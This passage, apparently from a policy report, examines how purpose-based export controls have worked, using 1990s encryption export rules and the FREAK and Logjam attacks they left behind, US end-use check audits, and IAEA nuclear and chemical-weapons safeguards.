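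According to Microsoft (1997), when a customer abroad connected to a bank, the browser looked for a special certificate on the bank's server. A certificate is a digital file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for whoever runs a website. If the browser found the special certificate, it switched on 128-bit encryption for that connection. Otherwise it used an ordinary connection, generally at 40 bits. Netscape called its version Step-Up, and Microsoft called its own Server Gated Cryptography. People who already had Netscape Communicator did not need to download a new version, according to a company announcement that Atkins (1997) forwarded to colleagues in *Netscape, 128-bit export*, because the strong encryption was already on their computers.

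VeriSign, an American certificate authority, was the first company to issue the certificates. The Commerce Department approved its plan in July 1997 after consulting the NSA and the FBI, according to a news agency story that Farber (1997) forwarded to his mailing list in *VeriSign Gets Commerce Dept OK For Issuance Of 128-Bit IDs*. American companies could use the certificates on servers in the United States, and financial institutions could also use them on servers abroad. Issuers had to sign contracts promising to supply only authorised users, according to Unmitigated Risk, a blog on internet security. NetIQ's *Using Step-Up Cryptography*, a manual for a network product, lists only one other issuer, Thawte.

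An unauthorised company could not make its own certificates, because the browser also had to contain a matching certificate from the issuer. Cook (1999), in *Re: VeriSign OK'd for strong-crypto exports*, wrote that this gave VeriSign "a real lock" on the market. VeriSign charged $895 a year for a special certificate and $349 for an ordinary one. Cook worked for C2Net, which sold an alternative, but the prices fit his explanation.

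The system had a clear advantage over a signed end-use statement because the browser checked for permission on every connection. It also gave the supplier some power after the sale. Green, a critic of the scheme, argued in *Re: Verisign gets export approval* (1997) that every buyer was letting VeriSign and the US government install a "master-off switch" in its business. In his account, VeriSign would revoke the certificate of any customer that the government no longer approved of.

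Weinstein (1997), a Netscape engineer, replied in the same discussion that the company's browser did not yet check whether a certificate had been revoked, so revoking one would have had no immediate effect. But both men agreed that the certificates lasted only a year, and VeriSign could refuse to renew one. The supplier could therefore stop a forbidden use within a year, which is slow for an internet service but still more than a pump maker can do about pumps already installed.

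### How well did the lock hold?

The restriction was much weaker in the browser, because the user controlled the computer it ran on. By October 1997 McKay was distributing Fortify, a free program that altered a few places in the export version of Netscape's browser. The browser's encryption functions had no built-in limit on key length, but the export version generated 40-bit keys. The altered browser could use 128-bit encryption with any website that supported it, whether or not the site had a special certificate. Foreigners could therefore already remove the restriction, while McKay noted that nobody had yet announced an approval for a bank outside the United States.

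There were other ways around the restriction. C2Net sold a program called SafePassage that added strong encryption to an ordinary browser, and a web server called Stronghold, which it made outside the United States. Foreigners could also download the full-strength American browser by claiming to live in the United States or Canada. This claim served as an end-user statement, but no licensing officer reviewed it. A Netscape manager told Computerworld New Zealand that the company could not prevent people from lying about where they lived.

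But getting around the restriction took some effort. Cook conceded that users had to install Fortify or SafePassage themselves, and that online shops did not want to put customers off by asking them to install anything. Companies therefore paid for special certificates even though their customers could get strong encryption free. The restriction kept strong encryption from people who had not thought about it, but not from anyone who wanted it and knew where to look.

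### What the controls achieved

This may have been enough for the NSA's purposes. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually be able to read less foreign traffic and hoped to delay that loss. An agency that intercepts huge numbers of messages benefits greatly if most people do not use encryption, even if some people encrypt everything.

The National Research Council committee agreed that the controls had appreciably slowed the spread of encryption. More than half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, and the controls had clearly limited foreign sales of American products with strong encryption. Very few foreign companies offered general software with encryption built in. Many separate encryption programs were available, but people used them less often because they were less convenient.

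The committee also had doubts about this argument. Few people used encryption even in the United States, where no law restricted its sale. Many foreigners might therefore not have used strong encryption even if it had been easy to buy, so the controls may have had less effect than their supporters thought. The committee thought encryption use was low probably because of both the controls and a lack of interest in security.

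The American comparison is imperfect, however, because the export rules also affected what Americans used at home. Netscape's free download had weak encryption because foreigners could download it too, and it was much more widely used in the United States than the stronger boxed version. Companies did not want to support two versions of a product, so they often sold the weak one everywhere. The FBI told the committee that the controls might well have slowed domestic sales of encryption products, which would have helped the agency because it relied on wiretaps.

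The controls were least effective against the best-prepared targets, because major powers designed their own encryption. The committee said that some foreign targets already used codes that were practically unbreakable. Small companies and poorer governments were less able to design their own and more likely to depend on commercial products. The controls therefore delayed the general use of encryption but could not keep it from a capable adversary.

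Export controls delayed the spread of strong encryption by limiting most foreign buyers to weak encryption. The exemptions for particular customers did not add to the delay, but they made the limit easier for governments and businesses to tolerate. Without them, officials would have had to either leave foreign banks with encryption that a student could break or allow strong encryption for everyone.

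### Why the government gave up

The first difficulty was foreign competition. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, including American ones. Critics of the controls often cited its survey, but many of the products were poor. One British program let users choose a key one character long. The surveyors had also obtained physical copies of fewer than a tenth of the products. A government study found no general-purpose software with encryption from foreign manufacturers. Much as with supercomputers, buyers had fewer complete foreign alternatives than the industry suggested.

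Writing software costs less than building supercomputers, and a single country with weak controls could become a supplier. Brokat, a German company, sold a 128-bit security package that sent a small program from the bank's server to the customer's browser. The Commerce Department let American banks use it with their foreign customers, according to a notice on the legal news site Mondaq. *Attack of the week* (2015), a post on the encryption blog Cryptography Engineering, recalls that American companies also hired foreign developers because strong encryption was easier to import than to export. In December 1998 Wassenaar members agreed to control mass-market encryption above 64 bits, which their earlier rules had exempted. This narrowed the gap between governments, but they could not recall software that people had already copied.

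The internet made copying hard to police. Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and someone else posted it to an online discussion group. People abroad could then download it, although Zimmermann had said nobody should use it outside the United States. By 1993 he was the target of a criminal investigation, which the Justice Department closed in January 1996 without charging him. Nobody could withdraw the program, just as nobody can withdraw the published weights of an AI model. The National Research Council committee thought two copies abroad were harmless but 20 million might threaten national security. The export rules did not depend on how many people used a program.

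Officials had trouble even defining an export. In 1994 the State Department appeared to accept putting encryption software on an American internet server if the file's name changed every few minutes and a public notice gave the current name and said the software was for American and Canadian use only. A foreigner who could read English could still have found the file within a few seconds.

Another dispute concerned Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which included the code for encryption programs. The State Department allowed exports of the book but not of a disk with the same code. The committee saw some logic in this, because a foreigner would have to type in the code from the book and might make mistakes. It also conceded that rules taken this far looked "manifestly ridiculous".

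Dan Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, argued in court that requiring a licence to publish encryption code violated the constitutional right to free speech. In April 1996 a federal judge accepted that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, counted as speech. In May 1999 an appeals court upheld a ruling in his favour. Other federal courts rejected similar challenges because they treated the code as something that performed a function. The courts had not settled the question when the rules changed, but the government faced a real risk of losing.

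Companies also complained that the rules cost them sales. The National Research Council committee could not estimate the affected market to within a factor of 100. Its lowest plausible figure was a few hundred million dollars a year, while estimates that included every product that might contain encryption reached tens of billions. Lost sales were hard to measure because nobody could reliably count the customers who had never asked for a quote. The committee also found that some companies were afraid to criticise the rules openly in case officials treated their next licence application less favourably. The industry had an interest in high figures, but its losses were likely to grow with online commerce.

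By 1998 the government had exempted so many customers that restricting the rest achieved less and less. In September 1999 the administration announced that it would allow most exports of strong encryption after a technical review, and the new rules took effect the following January. InternetNews' *Netscape Goes International with Strong-Encryption Browser* reported that Netscape was offering 128-bit browsers in 23 languages. Certificate authorities kept selling the special certificates, but the University of Cambridge's *Server Gated Cryptography*, a guide for website managers, pointed out that they made a difference only for old browsers, which were probably unsafe for other reasons.

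### The weak modes that stayed behind

Selling strong encryption to some customers and weak encryption to others meant that web servers had to support both. Many kept the weak modes long after the law had changed, because removing them might have cut off old browsers. In March 2015 researchers showed how to exploit the weak modes in an attack called FREAK.

The attack exploited the old 512-bit limit on public keys. A 512-bit key is easier to break than its length suggests, because an attacker does not have to try every possible key. The key is based on the product of two large prime numbers, and the attacker only has to find those primes.

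An attacker who could intercept a connection changed the browser's request for strong encryption into a request for the export version, and the server replied with a 512-bit key. Browsers should have rejected this key, but a bug made several of them accept it. The attacker could then work out the key's two prime factors and read or alter everything on the connection. According to Cryptography Engineering, factoring one key took about seven and a half hours and $104 of rented computing. Many servers reused the same key until they were restarted, so the attacker could break one key in advance and use it against many visitors.

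When the researchers announced the attack, more than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates accepted the old export keys, according to Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015). Among the million most popular website addresses, 9.6 percent of secure servers accepted them. The vulnerable sites included those of the White House, the FBI's tip line and the NSA.

Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, describe a related attack called Logjam, which they discovered in 2015. It targeted Diffie-Hellman, a method that lets two computers agree on a secret key using a large prime number that both know. Export rules had limited this prime to 512 bits as well. Unlike FREAK, which depended on a browser bug, Logjam used a flaw in the protocol itself. The server signed its reply without indicating whether it had chosen the normal or the export version, so an attacker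 could pass off one as the other.

Breaking these keys took about a week of computing for each prime, after which the researchers could break an individual connection that used that prime in about a minute. Servers mostly used the same few primes, and 82 percent of the vulnerable ones shared a single prime. The attack worked against 8.4 percent of the secure sites among the million most popular.

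Both attacks required someone to intercept the connection, which limited who could carry them out, and browser makers soon issued fixes. But most of the people at risk had never been targets of the export rules, and many had always had strong encryption. Adrian (2016) argued in a talk, *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, that the rules had damaged the design of internet protocols so badly that they were still harming people who used modern encryption 16 years after the US government had largely abandoned the rules.

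## How much do inspections after a sale reveal?

Officials can inspect a pump, a lathe or a computer after it is sold, but they could not check what the owner of a web browser was encrypting. American officials have inspected exported goods abroad for decades, and government auditors have examined the results several times since the 1990s. The audits show that officials visit few buyers and can establish little when they do.

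### From a shipping record to a rating

BIS uses the term "end-use check" for visits both before licensing and after delivery. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026), which covers exports related to Russia and Belarus, describes the steps. BIS specialists search shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments and buyers, and propose whom to visit. BIS notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and an officer arranges the visit with the US embassy's help. At the site, the officer looks for the goods, asks about them and collects documents. The officer then recommends one of three ratings, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

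| Rating | What it means | What BIS staff should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The officer found no sign of a violation | Nothing |
| Unfavourable | There are signs of a forbidden use, diversion or another violation | Put the buyer on an internal watch list and open an investigative lead |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused or nobody could find it | Put the buyer on the watch list and consider it for the public Unverified List |

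The officers who do most of these inspections live abroad. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024) counted 11 of them in nine countries. Elsewhere, BIS sends pairs of agents from the United States. They may make 25 to 30 checks in a week, but BIS can visit those countries only every two or three years.

Sometimes BIS asks a diplomat to do the check as a favour. GAO reviewed checks on firearms exports from fiscal years 2021 to 2023 and found 14 conducted by officers from the Commerce Department's trade promotion service. In 11 of these, the officer's job also included recruiting local businesses to attend an American gun trade show. Twice, the officer signed the buyer up for the show while completing the check. An officer who is recruiting for the show has a reason to hope that the buyer is honest.

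The host government can also limit what an inspector sees. When GAO compared four places in 2003, China limited the number of checks each year and required American officials to follow a set procedure. Russia and Hong Kong did not require advance notice of checks, and India had recently opened sites it had previously kept closed.

### One completed visit in China

China once allowed almost no checks after a sale. The Commerce Department approved 8,600 licences for exports to China worth about $6.4 billion in fiscal years 1990 to 1993. According to GAO, the department requested seven post-shipment verifications in that period, and the US embassy completed one. Officials also completed 37 of the 77 visits they requested before licensing, the lowest proportion among 21 countries of concern.

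Commerce officials blamed distance, cost and Chinese sensitivity about sovereignty, and said they had been seeking an agreement for ten years. But the department had not used its strongest leverage, the power to refuse a licence. It did not require a visit before approving a sale, and it approved nine applications after cancelling the visits it had requested. In one missile-related case, officials dropped their demand for a post-shipment verification because a colleague said it would be difficult to carry out in China.

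The Defense Department was stricter about American satellites due to launch on Chinese rockets. It insisted on sending its own engineers and space specialists to watch the equipment continuously while it was in China. They monitored five launch campaigns between December 1989 and January 1993. GAO thought only these controls seemed strict enough to minimize the risk. They suited satellites, which spend a limited time in China before launch, but a government could not afford to keep engineers beside every lathe for 30 years.

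### What inspectors checked when they got in

By the early 2000s American officials were making many more visits, and GAO studied what happened during them. In fiscal years 2000 to 2002, the Commerce Department approved 7,680 licences for 14 countries of concern, including China, India and Russia. It completed 428 post-shipment verifications there, equal to about 6 percent of the number of licences. The share of licences checked was a little lower, because some visits concerned goods that had not needed a licence.

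Officials had attached conditions to 99 percent of the licences. Some limited who could use the product, and others limited how the buyer could use it, for example by requiring that a chemical go only into medicines. Officials at several departments had agreed to sales because of these conditions and relied on the Commerce Department to enforce them.

GAO's staff read the reports on all 428 checks and interviewed 25 companies that had received a visit. Nine said the inspectors had neither asked about the conditions nor tried to verify them. Only five had a copy of the conditions. When asked for the conditions, one Indian company produced its sales contract because it thought they were the terms of payment. Such a buyer could break a condition without knowing it existed.

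In 104 cases the inspectors went to the importer's office instead of the company using the product, and they rated 57 of these checks favourable. In all, they gave 62 favourable ratings without seeing the item, more than one in six of their favourable ratings. In January 2003, for example, agents visited a Russian company that had imported thermal cameras for demonstrations. All but one of the cameras were away, so the agents accepted the company's account of them and rated the check favourable. The account may have been true, since demonstration cameras have to travel.

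Inspectors also lacked technical knowledge. GAO surveyed the 35 agents who had taken part in checks, and 26 replied. More than three-quarters of them had received no training in electronics, telecommunications and several other fields that together accounted for 89 percent of the checks. Yet about two-thirds said it was easy to assess compliance with conditions on computers and machine tools. They may have been thinking of conditions an inspector can check by looking, such as a ban on connecting a computer to an outside network. The visits to exported supercomputers had shown that it is much harder to tell what a program is calculating.

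Better preparation helped inspectors. In February 2003 the Commerce Department assembled a team of engineers to check chipmaking tools in China and gave them a day's training on the equipment and the licence. They concluded that the company had complied. A licence for such tools might limit how fine a circuit the buyer can make. An engineer can look for evidence of compliance in the machine and its products, but would learn much less about who eventually used the chips.

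The Commerce Department accepted GAO's recommendations but said GAO had overestimated the role checks were meant to play. GAO pointed out that the department's own guidance called them the first line of defence against illegal transfers after export.

### The audits of 2026

The May 2026 audit of Russia-related checks covered fiscal years 2022 and 2023, when the United States was trying to stop dual-use goods from reaching Russia through other countries. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General counted 676 checks that BIS recorded as mainly about Russia or Belarus. Of these, officers rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. The Senate subcommittee had obtained a broader count of 1,304 checks related to Russian diversion in the same two years.

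The auditors interviewed the specialists who chose the targets and found that most did not know about or did not use the document that set BIS's priorities. One looked for shipments from the previous 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. The specialists searched millions of records manually and with spreadsheets, which a senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack".

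BIS appears to have missed some likely places to look. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that four large American chip companies had exported nearly 12 times as much to Armenia in 2023 as in 2021. BIS made five checks in Armenia in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, and none in Georgia, another country through which traders were reportedly supplying Russia.

The auditors then examined the files of 157 checks and found that 111 lacked shipping records or other evidence in BIS's official system. When asked, the specialists supplied more documents for 79 of these, but for seven they could find nothing, not even the officer's report of the visit. Supervisors relied on the official system to decide final ratings, so they sometimes approved a rating without seeing the photographs or papers behind it.

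BIS also failed to act on some of the bad results. Specialists had not opened an investigative lead for seven of the 38 unfavourable checks, and had left 15 of the 94 unverified buyers off the watch list. Another buyer went on the list nearly two years after its check closed. In one case an officer found that a company had no premises in Hong Kong, where its goods were supposed to have gone, and recommended it for the public Unverified List, but nobody nominated it.

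A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), followed in June and covered checks in China and Hong Kong from fiscal year 2020 to 2024. BIS had approved 642 post-shipment verifications, and 99 of them were still open in its system. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, which concerned goods worth about $1.75 million. The other 76 were overdue for closure, half of them by more than a year, and the delay had kept 13 buyers with bad results off the watch list. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. They accepted the audit's recommendations and took action on the 13 buyers.

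The June audit compares the 642 verifications with 9,349,553 exports to China and Hong Kong, which is about one for every 14,600 exports. That total includes ordinary goods that need no licence, so the number of licence applications is a fairer comparison. According to GAO, BIS made 1,033 end-use checks worldwide in 2013 and 1,509 in 2023, while the licence applications it processed rose from 24,782 to 37,943. That is about four checks for every 100 applications in both years, though some of the checks were on exports that had needed no licence.

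### What does a favourable rating prove?

Officials do not describe a favourable rating consistently. The inspector general says it means the buyer is using the item in full compliance with the licence and the regulations. BIS told the Senate subcommittee it means that BIS has detected no violation. GAO describes it as a judgement that the party is a reliable recipient of American goods. GAO also notes that the party may be a freight company, in which case the inspector may confirm that it forwards goods properly without finding out where they ended up.

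BIS's description to the subcommittee is the safest one. At best, a favourable rating shows that a real company had the product at the declared address on the day of the visit and gave a believable explanation. It does not show what the company did with the product the week before, and a company that receives notice of a visit has time to hide evidence of misuse. Confirming a product's location and the company's explanation is more useful for a machine tool than for a computer.

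The ratings also don't show how often buyers divert goods. Of the 676 Russia-related checks, 5.6 percent were unfavourable, or 19.5 percent if every unverified buyer was dishonest. BIS chose these buyers because something about them looked risky, so the rate among ordinary buyers is probably lower. But inspectors may have missed violations among the 544 buyers they rated favourably, so the rate among the buyers they visited may have been higher. Nobody knows the size of either error. The unfavourable share rose from about 1 percent in 2022 to 7 percent in 2023, which could mean more diversion, better targeting or both.

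BIS could learn more by choosing some buyers at random and sending specialists to examine them thoroughly, though this would use some of its few visits on buyers who looked innocent. Without such a sample, BIS can count its visits but has, in the words of the May audit, "no real ability to measure" how much they improve compliance.

### When does lying pay?

Checks may prevent some diversion even if they rarely uncover it, because a buyer may behave better if it expects a visit. A simple calculation shows how much deterrence to expect. Lying pays if

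gain > (chance of a check) × (chance that the check exposes the lie) × (loss if caught)

Suppose a chemical company would gain $1 million by lying about how it will use its pumps and passing them to a missile programme. If the chance of a check is 6 percent, as in GAO's 2004 figures, and a check always exposes the lie, the company must stand to lose about $17 million for lying to be unprofitable. If a check exposes the lie only 30 percent of the time, the chance of being caught falls to 1.8 percent and the necessary loss rises to about $56 million. The 30 percent is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how often inspectors detect a lie.

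The same calculation applies to a seller that knowingly helps. The Senate subcommittee puts the maximum civil fine at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A seller with a 10 percent profit margin makes $1 million on a $10 million sale and risks a fine of up to $20 million. That fine is enough to deter the seller if every check exposes the lie, but far too small if only 30 percent of checks do. On a $50,000 sale, the profit is $5,000 and the maximum fine is 60 times as much. Fines alone therefore deter cheating on small sales better than on large ones, and only if officials impose the maximum. The subcommittee complained in 2024 that BIS had not imposed significant fines. In February 2026, BIS imposed the maximum, $252 million, on the toolmaker Applied Materials for exports to a company on the Entity List.

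The calculation leaves out several things that make lying riskier. A spy, a dismissed employee or a minister who boasts about it can also reveal a diversion. Criminal cases can lead to prison, which frightens people more than a fine on their employer. BIS also aims its visits at suspicious buyers, so a buyer who lies clumsily has a higher than 6 percent chance of a visit. Repeat buyers also face more risk. A buyer with ten separate licences, each with a 6 percent chance of a check, has a 46 percent chance of at least one visit. If a visit exposes the lie 30 percent of the time, the buyer has a 17 percent chance of exposure over the ten purchases.

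Other omitted factors make lying safer. A buyer with a good cover story may face much less than a 6 percent chance of a check. A front company that exists only to place one order loses almost nothing if it is blacklisted, because its owners can register another. A weapons programme may value the product so highly that no commercial loss would deter it. Deterrence therefore works best on established companies that want to keep buying American goods, which are generally not the buyers officials worry about most.

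### What checks are good for

Inspectors are better at finding out whether a buyer exists than at finding out what it does. BIS told the Senate subcommittee that about a quarter of its checks end in an unfavourable or unverified rating. Many of these ratings come from simple discoveries, such as an empty office or missing goods, that paperwork would not have revealed. Such findings can keep the buyer from receiving another shipment. BIS may also send agents to find out what the exporter knew, or to warn an innocent exporter to be more careful.

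Checks can also start investigations. In the May 2026 audit, 31 of the 38 unfavourable results were linked to an investigative lead. It is less clear how many leads end in a penalty. Commerce officials told GAO in 2004 that none of their closed enforcement cases had begun with a post-shipment verification, though their database did not record where cases came from. The 2026 auditors wanted to study how cases ended, but BIS had closed only seven of its 290 cases about Russia and Belarus. Investigations generally take four or five years, so the checks may yet lead to more prosecutions.

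A buyer can be blacklisted without a prosecution. But the watch list is internal, so exporters cannot check it before accepting an order, and a buyer on it can still get a licence. The public Unverified List warns every exporter, but BIS used it for only eight of the 94 unverified checks in the May audit. Acting on the results BIS already has may be the cheapest way to make visits more useful.

### Checks on weapons

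The State Department runs a separate programme called Blue Lantern for military equipment. According to a summary of the department's fiscal year 2025 report by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, an American trade law firm, officials started more than 390 checks in 82 countries and closed more than 350, of which 27 percent were unfavourable. The firm's earlier summary, *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*, put the unfavourable share for 2024 at more than a third.

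The two programmes count differently, which makes the Blue Lantern unfavourable rate look much worse than the one for dual-use goods. The most common cause of an unfavourable Blue Lantern result in 2025 was refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases, which BIS would normally rate as unverified. The Blue Lantern rate is close to the share of BIS checks rated either unfavourable or unverified, which is about a quarter. It also varies a great deal from year to year. In South and Central Asia it rose from 17 to 50 percent in one year, while in sub-Saharan Africa it fell from 40 to 10 percent. Each region had fewer than 30 new checks in 2025, so a few cases could account for much of the change.

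The other leading causes were unfavourable information about a buyer, failure to confirm an order or delivery, failure to confirm that a company existed, and insecure storage. These all concern who has the weapons and how safely they are kept, so inspectors don't have to work out what a weapon is for. This makes Blue Lantern's task easier than inspecting a factory that makes both airliners and fighters. But inspectors cannot track a weapon for its whole life. In 2023 an assassin killed an Ecuadorian presidential candidate with an American gun that had been legally exported to Peru.

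### Trusting the buyer in advance

Inspectors could also concentrate on a few trusted companies and stop reviewing every shipment to them, as the validated end-user programme was meant to allow. Once BIS had approved a particular factory, suppliers could ship eligible goods to it under a general authorisation, without applying for a licence each time. Chip plants in China belonging to the South Korean companies Samsung and SK hynix had this status. According to International Business Times UK's *US Quietly Greenlights Samsung and SK Hynix to Ship Chip Tools*, the companies had to meet continuing security commitments in return.

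In principle, this arrangement suits end-use restrictions better than a visit after a single sale. A chip factory is too large to move, and its owner has other business to protect. The factory also needs a continuing supply of tools and parts, so BIS could punish a violation by cutting off the next delivery. A front company would have difficulty qualifying. However, officials lose the chance to question each shipment, and the factory becomes more capable even if its owner keeps every promise.

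That disadvantage helped to end the arrangement for these plants. In *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) withdrew the status from Samsung, SK hynix and a plant in Dalian listed under Intel's name, effective 31 December 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS to Revoke VEU Status for China Facilities* (2025) reported that BIS called the programme a "loophole" because it let foreign companies send chipmaking equipment to China without specific licences. Its complaint concerned what the factories could obtain, not evidence that they had misused it.

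The government expected about 1,000 more licence applications as a result, according to MLex's *US Commerce removes certain export privileges for Intel, Samsung* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK hynix 2026 licenses for chipmaking tool shipments* reported that officials soon compromised, approving a year's supply of tools for both companies one day before the old status ended. BIS now also controls the plants' capacity and technology level, and can reconsider each year whether to allow more tool shipments.

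## Have limits by purpose lasted for any dual-use good?

Limits by purpose have lasted for decades on two kinds of dual-use goods, nuclear material and toxic chemicals. Uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, and chlorine can clean drinking water or kill people who breathe it. For each, nearly every country has joined a treaty that allows peaceful uses and bans weapons, and an international body sends inspectors to check compliance. Some members have cheated, and the nuclear rules in particular have changed as a result.

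### Checking a promise about uranium

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build any. They also let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, check all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. These checks are called safeguards, and American officials later borrowed the idea for computers.

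The promise bans nuclear explosives but allows some other military uses. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, a country may withdraw nuclear material from safeguards to power a naval vessel if it first pledges not to make explosives with the material during that time. The agency and the country must agree on when safeguards will stop and resume.

The IAEA designs its checks around how much material a country would need for a bomb and how long it would take to make one. It defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material at which it cannot rule out a nuclear explosive. For uranium, it counts only uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Highly enriched uranium is at least 20 percent uranium-235.

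| Starting material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to turn it into metal bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| The same materials, as pure compounds | Same | 1 to 3 weeks |
| The same materials, in used reactor fuel | Same | 1 to 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

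These times assume that the country has already built the necessary workshops and tested the other parts of the bomb. They determine how often inspectors need to visit. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

The basic method is material accounting, which resembles a stocktake in a shop. The operator of a plant records what arrives and leaves, and inspectors compare the records with what they find:

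unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − measured closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, it should have 550 kg left. If inspectors measure 548 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. This may be a measurement error or a sign of theft.

Inspectors can count fuel rods, but they have to weigh and sample powders, liquids and gases, and small errors add up in a large plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors doing a yearly stocktake could therefore miss enough plutonium for several bombs.

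Inspectors therefore use seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras, which record what happens between visits. These also make it harder to substitute dummy fuel or to borrow material from another site for the day of an inspection. In 2025 the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and made nearly 3,000 inspections and other field checks, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). For 2024 the agency reported more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites, an average of more than two per site, whereas American export officials check only a small fraction of the buyers they license.

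Accounting works for uranium because material in a fuel store cannot also be in a bomb. If inspectors find all the declared uranium, they know that nobody has made a weapon from it, without having to judge the owner's intentions. But they can find a pump at its declared address and still not know whether it has been used to help make a weapon.

### India's test and Iraq's hidden programme

Safeguards were much weaker in the 1950s, when Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor and the United States provided heavy water to run it. India promised to use them for peaceful purposes, but no international inspectors checked the reactor. In May 1974 India set off a nuclear device made with plutonium from the reactor.

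India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", so it could argue that it had kept its promise. *Assessment of U.S. and International Controls Over the Peaceful Uses*, a 1976 report by the U.S. Comptroller General, the head of GAO, rejected the distinction because the technology is fundamentally the same whatever the purpose of the explosion. The NPT already banned all nuclear explosives for countries without nuclear weapons, but India had not joined.

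GAO recommended that, with rare exceptions, the United States cooperate only with countries that joined the treaty or opened their whole peaceful programme to inspection. It also wanted suppliers to agree on common terms, so that none could win orders by requiring weaker safeguards. Suppliers had started to coordinate after India's nuclear test, and in 1992 the main group adopted inspection of the whole programme as a general condition of nuclear supply.

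Iraq had agreed not to use nuclear material for weapons when it joined the NPT, and the IAEA regularly inspected its declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council found a large secret uranium enrichment programme, part of it at a research centre that the IAEA had been visiting for years. GAO had warned in 1976 that inspectors had no authority to look for undeclared plants or stockpiles. Even perfect accounting of Iraq's declared material would not have revealed an undeclared plant.

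The IAEA responded by trying to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 it adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The agency also analyses samples and satellite images for signs of undeclared work. When it finds no sign of diversion or hidden activity anywhere in a country with the protocol in force, it can conclude that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It has reached this conclusion for 75 countries and is still evaluating another 63, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

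### What happens when inspectors lose access

Iran shows how quickly safeguards lose their value when inspectors lack access. In 2025 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s. On 12 June the agency's governing board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined on 22 June.

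By then Iran had accumulated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). The stockpile contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it before the attacks. A year later the agency could not say how large the stockpile was or where it was.

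Iran let inspectors back into most of the undamaged sites, but not the bombed ones. It argued that the attacks and the threat of more had made normal inspections impossible. The IAEA replied that Iran could not suspend its obligations. After further American and Israeli attacks began in February 2026, inspectors stopped work again, and by early June they had returned only to the Bushehr power station.

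Satellite images were a poor substitute for inspections. The IAEA saw regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but could not tell what the vehicles were doing. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the new plant was or whether it held nuclear material. The agency aims to verify highly enriched uranium every month, but had not done so for 17 months. This does not prove that Iran has diverted the uranium, but inspectors can no longer rule it out.

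The IAEA also has little power to stop a violation. Its safeguards warn other governments, which then have to decide what to do. In 1976 GAO found that the agency could inform its members and the United Nations, suspend a country's membership rights, and ask for the return of material it had sponsored, though nobody knew how to recover material from a country that refused. American and IAEA officials generally conceded that a country could get around the safeguards if it accepted the cost and the risk of detection. A country can also leave the NPT, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test.

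### A ban that depends on purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 and now with 193 members, relies more directly on purpose than the nuclear rules do. Under its general purpose criterion, every toxic chemical and every precursor (an ingredient for making one) counts as a chemical weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose.

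The Chemical Weapons Convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for purposes including industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Armies may also use them for purposes that don't depend on poisoning anyone, such as fuelling rockets.

The condition on type and quantity gives inspectors something to check. A laboratory with a few grams of the nerve agent sarin may be testing antidotes, but no antidote research needs ten tonnes, so an inspector who finds that much does not have to prove the owner's intent.

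The criterion also covers poisons that were unlisted or not yet invented when governments wrote the treaty. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that was not then on the convention's lists. It was still a banned weapon because of its purpose. Members later added Novichoks to the lists, a change that took effect in 2020.

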